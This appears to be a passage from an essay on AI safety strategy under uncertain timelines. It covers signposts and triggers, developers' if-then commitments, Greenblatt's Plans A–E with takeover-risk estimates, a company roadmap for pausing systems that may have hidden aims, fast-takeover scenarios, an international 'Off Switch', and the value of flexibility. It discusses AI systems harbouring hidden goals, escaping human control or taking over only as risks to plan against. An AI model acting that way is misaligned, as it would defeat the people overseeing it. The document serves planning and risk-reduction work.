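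The original and revised plans both require an upgraded or new barrier by 2070. The decision date moved earlier because the lead time grew from 20 years to 30. Downstream, the agency kept the 2040 deadline for raising the defences but increased the time for planning the work from five years to between 10 and 15. Planning that could have started in 2035 now has to start between 2025 and 2030, even before allowing for construction. An organisation that monitored only sea level would have missed both changes. AI safety planners could make the same mistake if they tracked forecasts of AI progress but not how long their own projects were taking.

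The 2070 date may be optimistic too. According to one assessment in e-mc2.gr's *Before the flood*, the present barrier could last until 2050 or 2060 if the agency reduces closures, improves its forecasts and raises London's defences. If that is right, the replacement would arrive at least ten years late. The Thames plan is good evidence that a public body can keep revising a long-term plan for more than a decade. It is weaker evidence that the body will act when a decision is expensive, because the new barrier has not yet been chosen. The estuary is also a much easier case than AI, because sea level rises slowly and engineers know how to measure it.

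### Three triggers for the 40-person organisation

A trigger combines a signpost and a threshold with a response agreed beforehand. The table illustrates how the 40-person organisation might use a few triggers. It is based on the split suggested earlier, with eight of the 22 technical researchers working on monitoring software. The dates and numbers are invented, and a real board would have to argue about each of them.

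| Assumption | Signpost | Threshold | Response | Lead time | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies will install monitoring software made by outsiders | Signed agreements to try it | No leading company has signed by 30 September 2027 | Move six of the eight monitoring researchers to tools for government inspectors | 6 months | Research director |
| AI progress will stay slow enough for projects of a year or more to be useful | Independent estimates of how much AI is speeding up AI progress | Two evaluators put the factor at 3 or more | Stop projects with more than 12 months to run and move ten more researchers to monitoring | 3 months | Executive director |
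| A legislature will consider a law on which decisions humans must make | A bill with government support | No such bill by 30 June 2028 | Move five of the ten policy staff to work with regulators that already have powers | 9 months | Head of policy |

The threshold of 3 is based on the organisation's nine-month lead time for a monitoring tool. If progress is running at three times its old pace, then by the time the tool is ready, models will be 27 months of old-pace progress beyond those it was designed for. Lifland and colleagues inferred a factor of about 1.7 in November 2026, which would make the gap about 15 months. The board might decide that even this is too much and lower the threshold.

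Lead times also show whether a trigger leaves enough time for its response. If no bill appears by the end of June 2028, the policy staff will need until the end of March 2029 to become useful to regulators, which leaves nine months before the organisation's money runs out. With a deadline of June 2029, they would become useful three months after the current budget ran out.

The triggers for company agreements and legislation take effect if a date passes with nothing signed or introduced, so a lack of news can't postpone them. The trigger for the speed of AI progress is weaker because METR needed 11 weeks inside Anthropic to produce its estimate, and a second evaluator might never get similar access. The board could require the executive director to bring the question to the next meeting if nobody has published a new estimate by the end of June 2027.

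Under RAND's rule about warning time, if progress could pass the threshold and become dangerous within two months, a response that takes three months would be late, so part of it has to start now. As a hedging action, the ten researchers who might have to move could each spend two days a month learning the monitoring code, for a total of 240 working days a year, a little more than one full-time post. A shaping action for the assumption about companies would be to pay for an outside security review of the software, since a company is more likely to install code that someone else has checked.

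Three rows are also far too few for a real plan. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions behind Google's April 2025 safety plan and argues that the plan fails if any one of them fails. If each condition independently has a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all eight hold is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, so the plan would fail more often than not even though each assumption looks safe. If two independent methods each had a 90% chance of satisfying a condition, the chance that at least one would work is 99%. One of the eight conditions has alternatives of this kind, and hedging actions can add them for the others.

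### If-then commitments

AI developers have adopted their own triggers, called if-then commitments. A developer promises to have protection Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay the model if the protection isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy research organisation.

His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The threshold, which he calls a tripwire capability, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. A developer whose model can do this must deploy it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice. It must also protect the model's weights, the learned numbers needed to run a copy, well enough that terrorists would be very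 unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should neither deploy the model nor store it. Karnofsky expects that, in practice, such a developer would have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

It's hard to know when a model has reached the tripwire. The most direct test would give the model to people with no expertise, tell them to build the weapon, and compare them with people who had no such help, but nobody can run that experiment safely. Testers can approximate it with laboratory tasks that involve harmless substitutes, but those are slow and expensive. Most developers in 2024 used simpler tests, such as questions about biology and chemistry. These are deliberately easier than the real task, so a model that does badly on them is probably far from the tripwire. A high score is harder to interpret, because the model might be close to the tripwire or might only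 be good at answering questions.

Because of this, Karnofsky recommends a buffer, so that the response begins when tests suggest the tripwire is near, before there is proof that the model has crossed it. The buffer has to cover both the time between tests and the time needed to put protections in place. If a company tests every three months and needs six months to finish its security work, a model could pass the warning level the day after a test and go unnoticed for three months, so the company would need a warning level at least nine months' progress below the tripwire. If progress became twice as fast, the same buffer would last four and a half months and the security work would be late.

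By September 2024, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published relatively detailed frameworks along these lines, though they varied in how much they settled in advance. At the time, OpenAI's framework barred the company from deploying models whose risk remained above "medium" after protections, and from developing models whose risk remained above "high". Google DeepMind's framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible protections but left the company to decide case by case which protections to apply. This gave Google more room to respond sensibly to an unexpected model, but it also meant the company had committed to less if a model crossed a threshold.

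### Plans that depend on political will

An if-then commitment concerns one developer and one model at a time. A safety organisation also needs to know how much help to expect from governments and from the companies themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, treats this as the main thing a plan depends on. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possible situations by political will and by how much time it would buy for safety work:

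- In Plan A, strong international cooperation allows about ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI capabilities rise slowly.
- In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years of lead time.
- In Plan C, the leading AI company uses its own lead of two to nine months over its rivals.
- In Plan D, hardly anyone in authority is interested, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

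He adds a Plan E for situations where almost nobody is making an effort and the priority is to create more political will. His estimates of the risk of an AI takeover run from 7% under Plan A to 75% under Plan E. These are one researcher's judgements, and the difference between them doesn't measure what the plans themselves achieve, because a world whose governments can cooperate for ten years is probably safer in other ways too.

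Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into Plans C and D, which gives the people inside AI companies a central role. The plan also affects what outside groups should work on. A team could spend three years designing ways for governments to verify an agreement under Plan A, but under Plan D it would do better to produce something small that a few sympathetic employees could use this month. A signed agreement between Washington and Beijing would be a signpost for Plan A, and a leading company's announcement that it would give up some of its lead for safety would be a signpost for Plan C.

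The AI Futures Project developed the most hopeful of these possibilities in *AI 2040*, a long scenario released in July 2026. It is subtitled *Plan A* because it is a recommendation rather than a prediction. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes it as a proposal to slow research, make AI companies more transparent, and spread power across more companies and countries. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays it to 2040. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox (2026) that the aim was to replace a race with roughly a decade of slower, more open development.

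A safety group that prepared only for this scenario would be relying on two governments to do something very difficult. In assumption-based planning, their cooperation would be a load-bearing and extremely vulnerable assumption. The scenario's alignment roadmap, a supplement on keeping AI systems to their makers' aims, therefore works out what a responsible company could do under Plan C. A disclaimer describes the supplement as "a very rough draft" that belongs with internal research notes. The supplement also says that a misaligned takeover may well be the most likely result even if a company follows the roadmap.

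### When a leading company would pause

The roadmap assumes that a company willing to make major sacrifices for safety is one to 12 months ahead of its competitors. The company's main problem is deciding when to use that lead. It can pause for six months only once, and if it does so too early, it won't be able to pause again when the danger is greater.

The roadmap has four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI speeds up the labour in AI research about threefold. In the second, AI systems could be capable enough to cause serious trouble if they had hidden aims, so the company works to limit that risk and get useful safety research from them. The third is a pause, in which the company stops increasing the systems' general capabilities and uses most of its lead to work on making them trustworthy. The fourth begins when the company hands the management of further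 AI development to the AI systems.

By default, the pause begins when the AI systems could do both AI research and the remaining safety research on their own, if people could trust them. More capable systems can do more safety research in each month of the pause, which is a reason to wait. But after this point, the writers expect the risk of losing control to grow. They also want the company to keep a little of its lead for after the pause, so that the AI systems don't have to cut corners to stay ahead.

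Some conditions would move the pause earlier. If the company could no longer control its systems safely before the default point, it might have to stop then, although the writers would accept some extra risk to save time for later. A company with an unusually large lead could slow down early and still have months left for the main pause. Poor security is a less obvious reason to pause early. If rivals are progressing mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, they slow down when the leader does, so the leader would lose little of its lead by pausing early.

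The company might also go further before pausing. This would make sense if stronger AI systems could do much better safety research that people could still check, though the writers doubt this will happen often because they expect human understanding to be the bottleneck. It would also make sense if the company had very good reason to believe it could prevent hidden aims in more capable systems, or if it had chosen a way out that needed a particular capability but didn't involve handing over to AI. In Plan D, the safety team might have no power to stop the company and would then have to time its work around whatever the company did.

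These branches are more useful than a fixed rule such as "pause in 2028" because each is linked to a reason. But they are still far from being triggers like those in the table, because someone has to judge whether an AI system could do all the remaining safety research, or whether rivals depend on stolen work. The company's executives might judge both in whatever way lets them continue. The writers themselves expect companies to go past the thresholds too quickly. To turn a branch into a trigger, a company would have to name the test, the result that requires a pause, and the person who can order it.

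### Why settle the response in advance

Advocates of preset responses argue for deciding in 2026 because people in 2028, though they will know more, will be under much more pressure. By the time a company finds out that its new model is dangerous, it may have spent billions on the model and promised it to customers, and a rival may be preparing to release something similar. An employee who wants to delay has to argue against all of that. An earlier agreement to delay shifts the burden to anyone who wants to go ahead, who must then explain why the agreement no longer applies.

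There are good reasons to distrust an organisation's judgement in the middle of a project. Popper (2022), in *Designing a Robust Decision–Based National Security Policy Process*, describes planning teams that read ambiguous evidence as encouraging and turn on colleagues who raise doubts late. Japanese officials later gave the name "victory disease" to this state of mind in their war staffs, which followed early successes in the Second World War. Popper also uses Herbert Simon's idea of uncertainty absorption. Junior staff know how shaky a piece of evidence is, but each summary on its way up the organisation leaves out some of the doubt, so the leaders receive a confident conclusion. A trigger would help because the leaders have already agreed which measurement they need to see. Popper's examples come from national security, though, and he wasn't testing triggers.

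Agreement can also be easier to reach in advance. Karnofsky points out that people who expect a dangerous capability next year and people who never expect it can sign the same if-then commitment. The first group expects the commitment to produce serious protections soon, while the second expects it to cost little more than regular tests. Once a model has crossed the threshold, everyone knows whom the commitment will burden, so it becomes harder to accept. The staff of the 40-person organisation could agree on the table of triggers while disagreeing about which catastrophe is coming.

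Naming the response early gives people time to prepare it. A company that knows what protection it will need, and roughly when, can hire the engineers to build it. Karnofsky quotes Anthropic's statement that several of its teams had to greatly increase hiring to have a reasonable chance of meeting its next safety standard in time. A company that left the question open might make a good decision in 2028 but need another year to carry it out.

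The main drawback is that the people who set a threshold may get it wrong. They could choose a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, or miss the assumption that fails, and an automatic response might then do harm. Dewar and colleagues also warn that someone may deliberately falsify a signpost, and a developer that wants to avoid a pause has an incentive to do so. Scheduled reviews may be a partial remedy. The managers of the Thames plan use them to revise the plan, based on indicators they chose beforehand. The board of the 40-person organisation could allow itself to change a threshold every six months but not in the weeks after a signpost appears. This would help prevent hasty changes, although companies that write their own triggers can also rewrite the rules for changing them.

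Preset responses also depend on having enough time between the signpost and the danger to carry them out. If a board expected a fast takeover to give three weeks' warning, and all its useful responses took a year, it could follow the five steps and still gain nothing by waiting for a signpost.

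## The case for committing early to fast-takeover scenarios

Three weeks' warning of a fast takeover would not be enough time to hire engineers, negotiate with an AI company and install monitoring software. People who favour early commitment therefore want safety organisations to commit now to preparing specifically for a fast takeover, even though it may never happen and some of the work might be wasted. They accept that risk because, if the danger develops slowly instead, other people will have years to respond.

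The case for committing early doesn't require confidence that powerful AI will arrive soon. Even Ord, whose median forecast is 2038, told Wiblin in August that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. The 40-person organisation needs all nine months to build a monitoring tool and persuade a company to install it.

### Why extra work counts for more against an early deadline

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, written partly in response to Ord's 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued that people may be neglecting scenarios in which AI comes soon, even if those scenarios are unlikely. He pointed out that many people will get the chance to work on risks that come late, but only those working now can do anything about risks that come early.

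Cotton-Barratt's argument depends on how much a little extra work helps. When nobody knows whether a problem will take ten researcher-years or ten thousand, he expects each doubling of the total work to add roughly the same chance of solving it. Going from 100 researcher-years to 200 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. One more researcher-year therefore matters less when other people will do a lot of work. A late deadline gives them more time, and the field will probably grow in the meantime.

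Suppose each doubling of the total work done adds five percentage points to the chance of success. One extra year of work then adds about 0.07 points if researchers will have done 100 years of work by an early deadline, but about 0.007 points if they will have done 1,000 years by a later one. Even if the early deadline is only a quarter as likely as the later one, the extra year is worth two and a half times as much when it goes towards the early deadline.

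Cotton-Barratt's formula for this comparison is:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

S stands for AI arriving soon, which he took to mean within 20 years, and L for AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. For each case, *p* is its probability, *v* is the value of a little extra work, *n* is the relevance of today's work, allowing for nearsightedness, and *r* is all the relevant work people will do before the deadline. The last fraction is inverted because an extra year of work is worth less when others do more. In the example above, the formula gives ¼ × 1 × 10 = 2.5.

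Cotton-Barratt collected guesses for each fraction from researchers at his institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, and their product implies that extra work on the early case is about 3.3 times as valuable. But he had only eight guesses for the first fraction and five for each of the others, and the guesses for the last fraction ran from 1.4 to 30. Multiplying the lowest guess for each fraction gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt acknowledged that using a different person's estimates could reverse the conclusion.

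The formula also assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work others do later. Ord's case for growth assumes the opposite, so Cotton-Barratt built another model to test it. In this growth model, the work on each problem grows exponentially, and a 1% boost today is still a 1% boost at the deadline. The boost then adds the same chance of success whenever the deadline comes. A researcher-year adds more to a problem that has received less work so far, because it is a larger percentage of the total. The median guess was that the later case had received three times as much work as the earlier one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. On this model, work on the later case is worth about one and a half times as much as work on the earlier one.

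He designed the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. He concluded that the two kinds of work are of broadly similar value, with a weak case for moving some effort towards the early scenarios. Citing the paper as proof that early scenarios should come first overstates his conclusion.

### How the case has changed since 2015

Cotton-Barratt wrote in 2015 that almost everyone thought AI would come later rather than soon. His 20-year window ends in 2035, and many forecasters now put much of their probability on AI arriving before then. That makes the first fraction in his formula larger and strengthens the case for early scenarios.

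If Ord is right that people already working on AI safety are hedging heavily against early arrival, early scenarios are less neglected than they were. But work on later scenarios has far more time to accumulate. Imagine a field of 1,000 people in which 800 prepare for AI in three years and 200 for AI in 15. If AI hasn't arrived after three years, all 1,000 work on the later case. The early case will have received 2,400 person-years of work by its deadline and the later case 12,600, more than five times as much. If today's work is equally relevant to both, an extra researcher should still choose the early case as long as it is more than about a fifth as likely as the later one.

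A more basic difficulty is that Cotton-Barratt compared early AI with late AI, not fast takeovers with slow ones, but similar reasoning applies to speed. In a gradual loss of control, governments and companies can join the effort after the danger becomes visible, whereas almost all the useful work on a fast takeover has to come beforehand. Less work therefore gets done in total, and each extra year counts for more.

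This holds only if a little extra work can help. Cotton-Barratt assumed that success becomes gradually more likely as work accumulates. But if preventing a fast takeover takes at least 500 researcher-years and the field will manage only 100 before it happens, one more would make no difference. Someone who thinks preventing a fast takeover in 2027 is nearly hopeless could reasonably ignore that scenario, however neglected it is.

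A commenter on Ord's *Broad Timelines* makes a more current case for concentrating on early AI. The commenter gives a 25% chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. Preparations are easier to design for a world that still resembles today's, and the commenter expects early arrival to be more dangerous, so preparing for it could reduce more risk. The commenter also expects work aimed at early AI to be useful if AI comes late, more so than work aimed at late AI would be if it comes early.

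That last claim matters a lot because, if true, committing early would sacrifice little. It is plausible for some work. An engineer who spends 2027 building monitoring software also learns how AI companies operate and how current models behave, whereas someone who spends 2027 on a theory for 2040 may have nothing that a company could use in 2028. But the commenter gives only an impression of how this has gone in practice, without data, and working on short deadlines can leave people with skills that soon go out of date.

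Committing to an early date can be embarrassing too. Cotton-Barratt noted that even if a 1% chance of early AI is the right estimate, in most of the other 99% of cases it will look in hindsight as if there was never any chance. Few people want to spend 20 years on something that will probably look like a waste of time, and he suspected that this discouraged work on early scenarios. He also warned that if the people who did this work sounded sure that AI was coming soon and it didn't, they could make it harder to get attention for the later and more likely danger.

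### Research that more people can't speed up

Some problems need a minimum amount of time as well as a minimum amount of work. Ord called this serial depth in his 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project. Builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Research is similar when each stage depends on the results of the one before, so adding money and staff later can't make up for the lost years.

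Ord was less certain about serial depth than about any other factor he discussed. He thought it was a reason to start some research early but couldn't say how many years early. Examples from business suggested a couple of years at most, and he didn't know how the benefit of an early start compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. If two years is right, serial depth is a reason to start in 2026 on research needed in 2028, but not on research needed in 2040.

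Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, expects much longer chains. In *A note about differential technological development*, he imagines that making an artificial general intelligence safe takes 1,000 researcher-years. People can share out 900 of them in five-year pieces, so 180 researchers could finish that part in five years. The other 100 consist of four tasks that each take 25 years from start to finish. More generally:

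shortest possible time = the larger of (divisible work ÷ number of researchers) and (length of the longest chain)

Hiring another 1,000 researchers would shorten the divisible part to less than a year if they could split it finely enough, but the whole project would still take 25 years. If dangerous AI is 26 years away, the researchers finish with a year to spare, but they finish a year late if something brings it forward by two years. Soares used the example to argue against safety researchers who speed up AI progress and defend this by saying their work helps safety even more. He made up the numbers and says his real view is more complicated.

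He doesn't think all safety research is like this. Many people can observe the behaviour of current models at the same time. Theoretical work on how minds pursue goals is harder to divide among researchers, and in the worst case a field might have to train a new generation on a half-right theory before anyone can see what is wrong with it. Safety research that depended on such slow progress would need decades.

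In the discussion under the post, one critic points out that Soares's examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineering often goes much faster when many people join in, as it has in wartime. Another commenter concedes that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody has worked out what to build, but says alignment research hasn't reached that point. A different critic expects AI to improve slowly enough for researchers to make a human-level system safe and then use it to help with the next one. That would shorten a chain of research steps in a way that hiring people can't, but it requires a slow transition, which people who fear a fast takeover don't expect.

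Chains of dependent steps could also slow AI progress itself. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that the tools for dividing and coordinating research limit how much effort a project can use. It gives the example of engineers improving a factory that makes robots. They have to find, install and test a possible improvement, probably several times, and more staff can't remove the waiting. An accurate simulator could, because it would let them test many changes at once. Teams of AI agents that share out a project might have a similar effect on research.

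If such limits hold back AI companies as much as safety researchers, a fast takeover is less likely and there is more time to prepare. The worst case is that AI companies find ways around the limits and safety researchers don't, which could happen if AI companies mostly need experiments that can run in parallel while safety research depends on a few deep ideas.

Serial depth is a good argument for starting slow research early. But it is a weak argument for preparing for 2027, because nobody can finish a 25-year chain of research in one year. Long chains give a board that expects a fast takeover soon a reason to either choose protections that don't need such research or find a way to delay AI until the research is done.

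### Leverage in 2027, 2035 and 2045

How much good people can do varies by scenario, regardless of how likely each scenario is. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note from January, calls this leverage and compares it across three dates by which AI might fully automate AI research.

If the first transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very probably build it. Its capabilities may rise very quickly, and governments will have had little practice with AI. Safety funders may be rich from investments in AI companies but unable to spend most of the money in time. By 2035, China could well be ahead, and society will have had a decade to get used to AI at the present level or better. By 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and the transition will probably be slower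 than it would be in 2027 or 2035.

Forethought accepts that early scenarios are more neglected and carry a higher risk of AI takeover. But it also asks how good the future would be if people prevented a takeover, since that affects how much prevention is worth. The two authors, who appear in the note as Mia and Will, each estimated four probabilities:

- avoiding a world in which fewer than 20 people control almost everything
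- avoiding other disasters, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic
- having enough people in power with good enough values
- avoiding serious failures in how people revise their values or reach compromises

Multiplying the four gives a rough chance of a near-best future, provided that AI hasn't taken over.

| AI research fully automated by the end of | Mia's estimate | Will's estimate |
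|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

Mia and Will both think the future is most valuable in the 2035 scenario. They rate the 2027 scenario lower mainly because a fast transition makes it easier for a few people to seize power, and the 2045 scenario lower because authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence. Mia estimates that the future is worth 29% more in the 2035 scenario than in the 2027 one, and Will estimates 54% more. On these estimates, reducing the risk of a takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario does as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

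Forethought finds it plausible that researchers and policymakers who already know the field could clear that bar, because they can start work immediately and there won't be time to train others. Funders are in a different position, because they would struggle to spend tens of billions of dollars effectively by the end of 2027. By 2035 there would be more organisations to support, and perhaps human-level AI researchers to pay for. The effective altruism movement, which supports a lot of AI safety work, has historically grown by 10–25% a year, and nine more years at those rates would multiply its resources by 2.4 to 7.5. Forethought therefore suggests that funders concentrate on scenarios closer to 2035. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups that use AI, it tentatively recommends looking ten years or more ahead.

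These estimates are very weak evidence. The authors describe many of their numbers as guesses they can't fully explain, and say they might have ranked 2027 first on another day. There also seems to be an arithmetic error, since Mia's four probabilities for 2045 multiply to about 0.16, not 0.14. Correcting this doesn't change the ranking, but the ranking also depends on contestable judgements about China and about what makes a future good. Forethought's more useful point is that the value of acting early depends on what a person has to offer.

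The 40-person organisation's main resource is its staff. Its 22 technical researchers are trained and available in January, so by Forethought's reasoning they have more reason to work on early scenarios than its funders have to hurry their spending. The organisation can't save money for 2035 itself, because its funding runs out in 2029. Only the funders can do that, using money they haven't already given to organisations like this one.

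Forethought acknowledges that its comparison also leaves out how likely each date is. A board that thinks 2027 is five times as likely as 2035 should normally prepare for 2027, even if its work would achieve somewhat less in that case.

### Building an off switch before deciding to use it

If safety research can't be finished in time, people could try to gain time by stopping or slowing AI development. A government couldn't do this in three weeks without having prepared. It would need to know where the powerful computers were and who was using them, have the legal power to shut them down, and have some assurance that other countries were doing the same.

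In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) of MIRI's technical governance team propose building these capacities well before anyone agrees to use them. Their proposed "Off Switch" would include the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. They list about 400 research questions on AI governance, including how to monitor large collections of chips, how to use controls on specialised chips to enforce a long moratorium, and what a government should do in an AI emergency.

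Barnett and Scher distinguish the Off Switch from a Halt, which would be an enforced worldwide moratorium on the most advanced AI development and deployment. They think a Halt will eventually be necessary and might last decades. They recognise that it doesn't have enough political support, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". Someone who doubts that AI could escape human control might still want the Off Switch, because its monitoring could also help governments stop terrorists from getting dangerous AI.

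Governments that want to be able to decide later whether to stop have to commit early to the work that makes stopping possible. People have to spend years on specific things, such as tracking chips and negotiating inspections, that may prove useless for anything else. Suppose inspections take three years to set up and a government gets six months' warning. Unless work begins at least two and a half years before the warning, the government won't have the option to stop when it needs it.

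The Off Switch could also help against more than one kind of danger, because it is meant to cover both urgent shutdowns of AI systems and long pauses in development. It would help less against a gradual loss of control in which every country relies on AI for ordinary work and nobody wants to turn it off. Even then, the monitoring could show governments how much countries had come to rely on AI.

A proposed Conditional AI Safety Treaty would settle part of the decision in advance through an if-then commitment between countries. The signatories, which would have to include at least the United States and China, would promise to halt potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Government AI safety institutes would judge when that point had come. Developers could continue work on advanced general systems if they showed a regulator that the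 risk was below a set level, such as 0.002% a year. Work on narrow systems, such as those for climate modelling, would be unaffected.

As with companies' if-then commitments, countries that doubt the danger could sign alongside those that fear it. But the treaty would leave very difficult judgements until later. Nobody can yet measure an AI system's chance of escaping control with a precision anywhere near a few thousandths of a percentage point. And if AI could go from below the threshold to out of control within weeks, the institutes might decide too late.

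### The July 2026 letter

On 28 July, employees of several leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing AI progress. According to SiliconANGLE, the signatories worry that automating AI research could make progress too fast for people to understand or control the results. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

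The letter doesn't call for a slowdown now. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, strongly supports the request but would go somewhat further. Fortune (2026) found the wording careful and slightly vague, and suggested this might reflect the political climate. The vagueness probably made it easier for so many people to sign, but it also means the signatures don't show how many signers would support an actual halt, or what evidence would persuade them it was time for one.

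Companies need shared tools because a company that slows down alone can fall behind. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma. All the companies might prefer a world in which everyone slows down, yet each has a reason to keep going, either to get ahead of rivals that slow down or to keep up with those that don't. Some companies paused parts of their work in 2026, but one company's pause doesn't bind the rest. Reliable monitoring would help because each company could then promise to slow down only while the others did.

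A September letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website asks AI companies to negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government, and to let independent third parties verify that everyone is following it. The letter presents this as an addition to state, federal and international action. A voluntary framework might be quicker to set up than a treaty, but a company could leave it when slowing down became most expensive.

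Governments already have some power over AI companies. Fortune reports that two of Anthropic's most capable models went offline for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of a model after officials assessed its capabilities. These cases show that the US government can delay the release of an American model, but not that it could stop a company from training one in secret or do anything about a model in another country.

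### What the means of stopping might cost

Barnett and Scher acknowledge several drawbacks. An Off Switch would be hard to build, and a Halt would delay the benefits of AI, such as new medicines. A Halt also isn't a complete strategy, because somebody would still have to work out how to make advanced AI safe during the pause. And a worldwide system that can monitor computing and shut down projects could help an authoritarian government control its people or its rivals. They think careful design and shared control between countries could reduce this danger. They rate the risk of losing control of AI as low with an Off Switch and a Halt, and high if governments leave companies mostly alone. But the low rating appears to apply to a Halt that countries successfully enforce, so we can infer little from it about what would happen if they tried and failed.

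Delay also has less obvious drawbacks. Forethought argues that the years before superintelligence may be unusually dangerous, because AI could help terrorists make biological weapons and great powers might go to war over who will lead. If so, prolonging that period would create more chances for a disaster. A later transition might also give authoritarian governments more influence over it. Forethought was considering delay from any cause, though, and an enforced international agreement to slow down might reduce the risk of war. The objection is much stronger against a slowdown by American companies alone, since that would let rivals catch up.

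A pause might also make later progress more abrupt. In the discussion of Soares's post, one commenter wants a long interval between understanding roughly how to build human-level AI and building something far more capable, and suggests that keeping actual systems close to what is technically possible could help. But if a Halt stopped companies from training new models while chips and ideas kept accumulating, the first models after the pause might be far better than the last ones before it. Limiting chip production might prevent some of that, but would require a wider and more intrusive agreement.

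An Off Switch could even encourage recklessness. Executives and ministers who believed they could stop at any time might take greater risks, then find that the switch didn't work or that nobody would use it. This is a reason to test the arrangements with short, rehearsed shutdowns while the stakes are still low.

The 40-person organisation could help build the means of stopping AI with a modest commitment of staff. It could assign three of its ten law and policy staff to work out what powers an American or British regulator would need to order a halt, and two engineers to study how an inspector could check that a data centre had obeyed. Over three years, this would take 15 of the organisation's 120 staff-years. If a fast takeover came in 2027, this work would probably be too late to help, and the monitoring software would matter more. If AI capable of a takeover did not arrive until 2032,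 the five staff would have started just early enough to give a government something to build on.

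## What flexibility is worth: a model of the choice

When the 40-person organisation assigns a researcher to monitoring software or an off switch, it can't get back the time they spend. If it keeps researchers free, it loses the progress they could have been making. To compare the two options, the board needs some idea of how much being able to decide later is worth.

Economists worked out how to value flexibility while studying the loss of wild land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that the case for postponing irreversible development is stronger when people will learn more about its consequences before they next have to decide. Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. Economists use the term quasi-option value for the extra value of waiting. Twenty years later, Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck made a related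 argument about business in *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A company that builds a factory now gives up the chance to wait and see how much its product will sell for, and Dixit and Pindyck counted that lost chance as part of the factory's cost.

The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter from a guide to cost-benefit analysis, gives the example of a country that could clear a forest for farming now or wait until it learns how valuable the forest is. If the forest turns out to be very valuable, keeping it gives a total benefit of 320, against 140 for clearing it late. If it turns out to be worth little, keeping it gives 60 and clearing it late still gives 140. A country that waits can keep the forest in the first case and clear it in the second, but one that clears it at once gives up that choice.

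Waiting is useful here because the country is uncertain, can't easily undo the clearing, and will learn something before it has to choose again. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a formula for the value of that learning, which in words is:

value of learning = average of the best result in each case − best average result from a single choice

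A planner who learns the facts before acting can pick the best action for each case instead of one action for all of them. This planner never does worse than one who learns nothing, because the planner can always ignore the information.

### Choosing between two agendas

Suppose the board is choosing between two agendas and thinks they are equally likely to be right. The organisation's work is worth 10 if it picks the right agenda and 2 if it picks the wrong one. Waiting leaves less time for the work, which reduces these values by 20%, to 8 and 1.6. The expected value of each plan is its average result, weighted by probability.

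| Plan | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Choose now | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 | 6 |
| Wait and learn nothing | 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 1.6 | 4.8 |
| Wait and learn the answer for certain | 1 × 8 | 8 |
| Wait for a signal that is right 70% of the time | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 1.6 | 6.08 |
| Wait for certain learning, with a 30% chance that the deadline passes first | 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 0 | 5.6 |

If the board is sure to learn the answer in time, it should wait. A signal has to be right about 69% of the time to make up for the delay, so one that is right 70% of the time barely does. Even if the board were sure to learn the answer eventually, a 25% chance of missing the deadline would cancel the whole benefit of waiting. With both a 70% signal and a 30% chance of missing the deadline, waiting would be worth only about 4.3.

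Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, distinguishes two values that are easy to confuse. Quasi-option value is what learning adds for someone who has already decided to wait, while Dixit and Pindyck's option value is the net gain from being able to wait at all. In the example with certain learning, quasi-option value is 8 − 4.8 = 3.2, but option value is only 8 − 6 = 2. With the 70% signal, the figures are 1.28 and 0.08. Traeger shows that the two concepts can differ, although Fisher had argued that they were formally equivalent.

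The board should base its decision on the net gain from waiting. In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) corrected another economist who had confused this with the value of learning, and noted that Arrow and Fisher never claimed that people should always postpone irreversible steps. With a 30% chance of missing the deadline, learning still improves the result of waiting, but the board would do better to choose now.

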